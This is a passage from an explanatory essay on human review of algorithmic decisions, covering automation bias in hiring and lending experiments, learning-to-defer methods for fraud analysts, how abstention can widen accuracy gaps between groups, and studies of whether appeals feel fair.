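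5 + (1 − *p*) × 0.57 × 100 + *p* × 0.29 × 50 = 62 − 42.5*p*.

At every value of *p*, either doing nothing or acting at once now has a lower expected loss than human review, whereas review by perfect reviewers was worthwhile for *p* from 0.10 to 0.95. The county's staff were choosing whom to visit rather than whom to punish, and they sometimes had good reasons to drop a high-scoring case, such as a recent investigation. The 57% and 29% are therefore not true error rates, but the calculation shows how much the case for human review depends on reviewers' accuracy.

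### When reviewers repeat the machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research finding that complex tasks and time pressure make it worse. The opposite tendency, ignoring a tool after seeing it make mistakes, is called algorithm aversion.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) tested whether professionals would correct a biased AI. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, first asked 528 people to do sums for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan to pay back. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom they would hire or lend to. They saw six facts about each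 applicant, including gender and nationality, and earned more if the person they chose did well.

Some of the professionals decided alone. Others got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told them which AI they had. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and many participants preferred applicants from their own country.

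The reviewers often overrode the AI, but no more often when it discriminated than when it didn't. In a conference abstract on the experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that reviewers followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases. With two applicants to choose from, tossing a coin would match the advice 50% of the time.

They also had less information than the Allegheny staff, who could check a score against a phone call and a full file, and they had a financial reason to accept biased advice. In the researchers' checks, the discriminatory models correctly predicted who would do well more than 91% of the time, compared with less than 85% for the fair ones, although there was no separate test data to confirm this. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.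 EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers such guidance and data on their own decisions.

HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a more recent hiring experiment at the University of Washington, in which participants picked three people to interview from five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified. They chose first without advice, then with advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, and their choices mirrored the bias. The trade press has also reported agreement rates much higher than 55%, for example in Norton's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (2026). These rates depend heavily on the task. Agreement should be higher when candidates are equally qualified, because reviewers then have little besides the advice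 to go on.

People can also improve on an AI's output. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, found that recruiters produced candidate lists with a fairer gender balance than an AI did alone, especially when they deliberated more. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves. Their task required them to find candidates the AI had not suggested, whereas a reviewer who only has to approve or reject a flag can finish without looking further.

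A more accurate model may make human review less reliable. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to make an effort as an AI becomes more accurate, so the combined result of human and AI can get worse. If one flag in 100 is wrong, a reviewer who approves every flag without reading it is right 99% of the time, but the review does nothing to protect the user who was wrongly flagged.

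In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight gives governments a false sense of security. It lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm, because a person was supposed to catch the errors. The Allegheny results show that oversight sometimes works, so Green would be wrong to conclude that reviewers never help. His argument is much stronger against laws that merely require a human to be involved. Such a law would treat the Allegheny screeners, who had their own evidence, the same as the Michigan employees who applied MiDAS's own logic trees.

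### How a model learns to pass cases to a person

Reviewers have limited time, so someone has to decide which cases they see. Under Chow's rule, a system sends a case to a reviewer when the model's confidence is low, whether or not the reviewer would do better. *Learning to defer* also considers the reviewer's likely accuracy. If a model is 70% confident, an analyst who gets 90% of similar cases right should decide the case, but the model should decide if the analyst gets only 60% right.

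Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, developed a version for teams of fraud analysts. It works as follows:

1. Train one model on past cases to estimate the probability of fraud.
2. Train another on the analysts' past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to judge a particular case correctly. One analyst's decision per case is enough, and many firms have no more than that.
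3. In training both models, give more weight to the cases where a mistake would cost more.
4. For each batch of cases, such as a day's alerts, search for the assignment with the best expected result that keeps everyone within their capacity.

The last step matches reviewers to cases across the whole batch because the best reviewer for one case may be more useful on another. Suppose Ana would judge case X correctly 95% of the time and case Y 90% of the time, while Ben would judge them correctly 90% and 60% of the time. Each has time for one case. If Ana takes X because she is the better reviewer for it, Ben is left with Y, and they get 1.55 cases right on average. Swapping the cases raises the average to 1.80.

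Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested the method on a public set of one million artificial bank account applications modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An initial model raised alerts on suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and a second model split the alerts about equally. The table shows the average cost per 100 alerts when the initial model flagged 5% of genuine applications. Accepting one fraudulent application counts as a cost of 1, and each row assumes a different cost for refusing a genuine applicant.

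| Cost of refusing a genuine applicant | Refuse every alert | Model decides alone | Random assignment | Earlier learning-to-defer method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |

The researchers report an average saving of 8.4%, which roughly matches the average saving over the earlier method across all six scenarios they tried. Compared with random assignment, the average saving is about 13%. In the top row, the new method was not clearly better than the earlier method or random assignment. The system's predictions of which analyst decisions would be correct were worse than guesswork there, so using them to choose between analysts could help little.

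Real analysts might not produce these savings. The researchers designed the simulated analysts to do better, on average, than refusing every alert, which helps explain why even assigning alerts to the team at random cost less than leaving everything to the model.

The measure also leaves out most of the harm a wrong refusal does to the applicant. In the middle row, one accepted fraud counts as much as about 18 wrongly refused applicants. The simulated analysts in that scenario refused about 34% of the alerts they reviewed, and 73% of the people they refused were genuine. A method can therefore score well while refusing many honest people. Alves and colleagues left fairness to future work, but they did anticipate that the best analysts might receive the hardest cases and so appear to perform worse. Giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases would make the comparison fairer and provide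 fresh data for retraining.

### Why abstaining can widen gaps between groups

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* tested models on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, and found that abstaining can widen gaps between groups. In each dataset, models tended to rely on a misleading clue. Some learned to detect fluid around the lungs partly from the tubes doctors use to drain it, so they did badly on patients who had the fluid but no tube, who may still be waiting for a diagnosis.

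In a task that involved judging how two sentences relate, answering only half the questions instead of all of them raised the model's accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. In a hair-colour recognition task where the models used gender as a clue, abstaining lowered accuracy for the worst-served group.

To see why, suppose a model judges 100 people from a common group and 100 from a rare one.

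| Group | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Unsure and right | Unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 70 | 2 | 20 | 8 |
| Rare | 20 | 40 | 25 | 15 |

If the model decides every case, it judges 90% of the common group and 45% of the rare group correctly. If it decides only when confident, its accuracy rises to 97% for the common group but falls to 33% for the rare group. Human reviewers get the 40 unsure cases from the rare group, most of which the model would have judged correctly, but never see the 40 people it confidently misjudged.

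The researchers proved a general version of this result for groups in which the model's confidence follows a common type of symmetric distribution, such as a bell curve. Abstaining makes the model more accurate for a group if it is right about more than half of that group, and less accurate if it is right about less than half. Even when accuracy improves for a group, it can fall further behind the accuracy for other groups.

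As a remedy, they first reduced the gap by training models to do as well as possible on whichever group was worst served. Letting the models abstain then helped every group. But this requires a group label for each training example, and a bank or platform may have none for night workers or people who share an address. Learning to defer could help if analysts judge such people better than the model does, but the system would need enough reviewed examples to detect this, which is another reason to send analysts some randomly chosen cases.

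### Do appeals make people feel fairly treated?

An appeal can correct for facts that the first decision missed if the second reviewer considers them. According to TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for platform safety staff, an appeal that closely copies the original review is more consistent with it but may repeat its mistakes. Other processes add the user's explanation and history. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) reports that volunteer moderators on Reddit put considerable effort into investigating ban appeals and wanted to keep control of each decision.

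Most experiments on appeals measure how people feel about them. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared several ways of appealing a social media moderation decision with having no appeal. None of the appeal designs made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control. In their appeals, participants objected to the decision, the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency. A reviewer who can only restore or remove a post can't answer most of those complaints. In follow-up workshops, described in *Contestability for Content Moderation* (2021), people from communities that had had trouble with moderation wanted representation, better communication and compassion.

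Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) found a more positive result for appeals in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They asked 267 people to judge how a bank had treated Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application it had rejected. Participants read randomly assigned versions of the case, with or without reasons for the refusal, a human check and a right to appeal. The reasons showed how much each fact had counted and what would have changed the outcome.

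Giving reasons made people rate the information Kim received as fairer, and a right to appeal made the procedure seem fairer. The human check had no detectable effect, and the data favoured no effect over an effect by about seven to one. An employee reviewed a case only if the algorithm's confidence was low. This abstention design can miss mistakes the algorithm makes with high confidence.

Even with a right to appeal, participants didn't think that Kim had much of a say. They gave these average ratings on a scale from −3 to 3:

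| Kim's right to appeal | Having a voice | Influence over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and send new information to the original decision-maker | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask a different person for a new decision | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Ratings differed little between the two kinds of appeal, although only one let Kim add information. Participants were reading about a stranger's loan, and people who had lost their own money or account might care more about the difference. Reading about a stranger may also help explain why appeals improved ratings here but not in the moderation experiment, although the two teams also tested different decisions and asked different questions.

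*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) later found some benefit from human involvement. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes, then tested scenarios about detecting illegal holiday rentals on 223 participants. Participants considered a human working with an AI more capable and better-intentioned than an AI alone, and those who thought the decision-maker capable also tended to find the process fairer. This doesn't overturn the 2023 result, because the study concerned public enforcement rather than a private loan and its questions focused more on who was deciding.

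### Feeling fairly treated and getting the right result

The people who read about Kim never learned whether Kim could have repaid the loan, so their ratings can't show whether explanations, human checks or appeals would have helped the bank decide correctly. A bank could explain every refusal politely, hear every appeal and still never correct a mistake. Discord, by contrast, restored thousands of wrongly banned accounts in bulk without hearing from most of their owners.

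Explanations can increase trust without making decisions more accurate. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2023) studied people making decisions with advice from an AI. Explaining which features the AI had used changed how fair people thought it was, and their view of its fairness was related to how closely they followed its advice. But the explanations did not help them tell its correct recommendations from its incorrect ones.

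An explanation may help the person accused more than it helps a reviewer. A council officer who reads that a second adult is registered at an address can't tell whether that adult lives there, but the mother whose son moved out knows at once what is wrong. She may still need help to prove it. In a separate report on 21 interviews, Yurrita and colleagues found that people who rent out their homes wanted help understanding a decision, support in contesting it and clarity about who was responsible.

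How fair an appeal seems can also affect accuracy indirectly. People who expect to be ignored may not appeal, so mistakes in their cases go uncorrected. The ratings above can't measure this effect either, because participants in the loan study didn't have to decide whether to appeal.

A platform could measure both how users feel about appeals and how accurate the decisions are in one experiment. It could randomly assign banned users to different appeal processes, have separate experts determine which bans were wrong, and calculate the share of all wrongly banned users, including those who never appealed, that each process restored. It would also need to count the violators each process let back in, since a process that restored everyone would otherwise look perfect. If one process restored 50% of wrongly banned users and another 60%, about 390 such users in each group would usually be enough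 to detect the difference. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, so the largest companies have more than enough cases for such a test.
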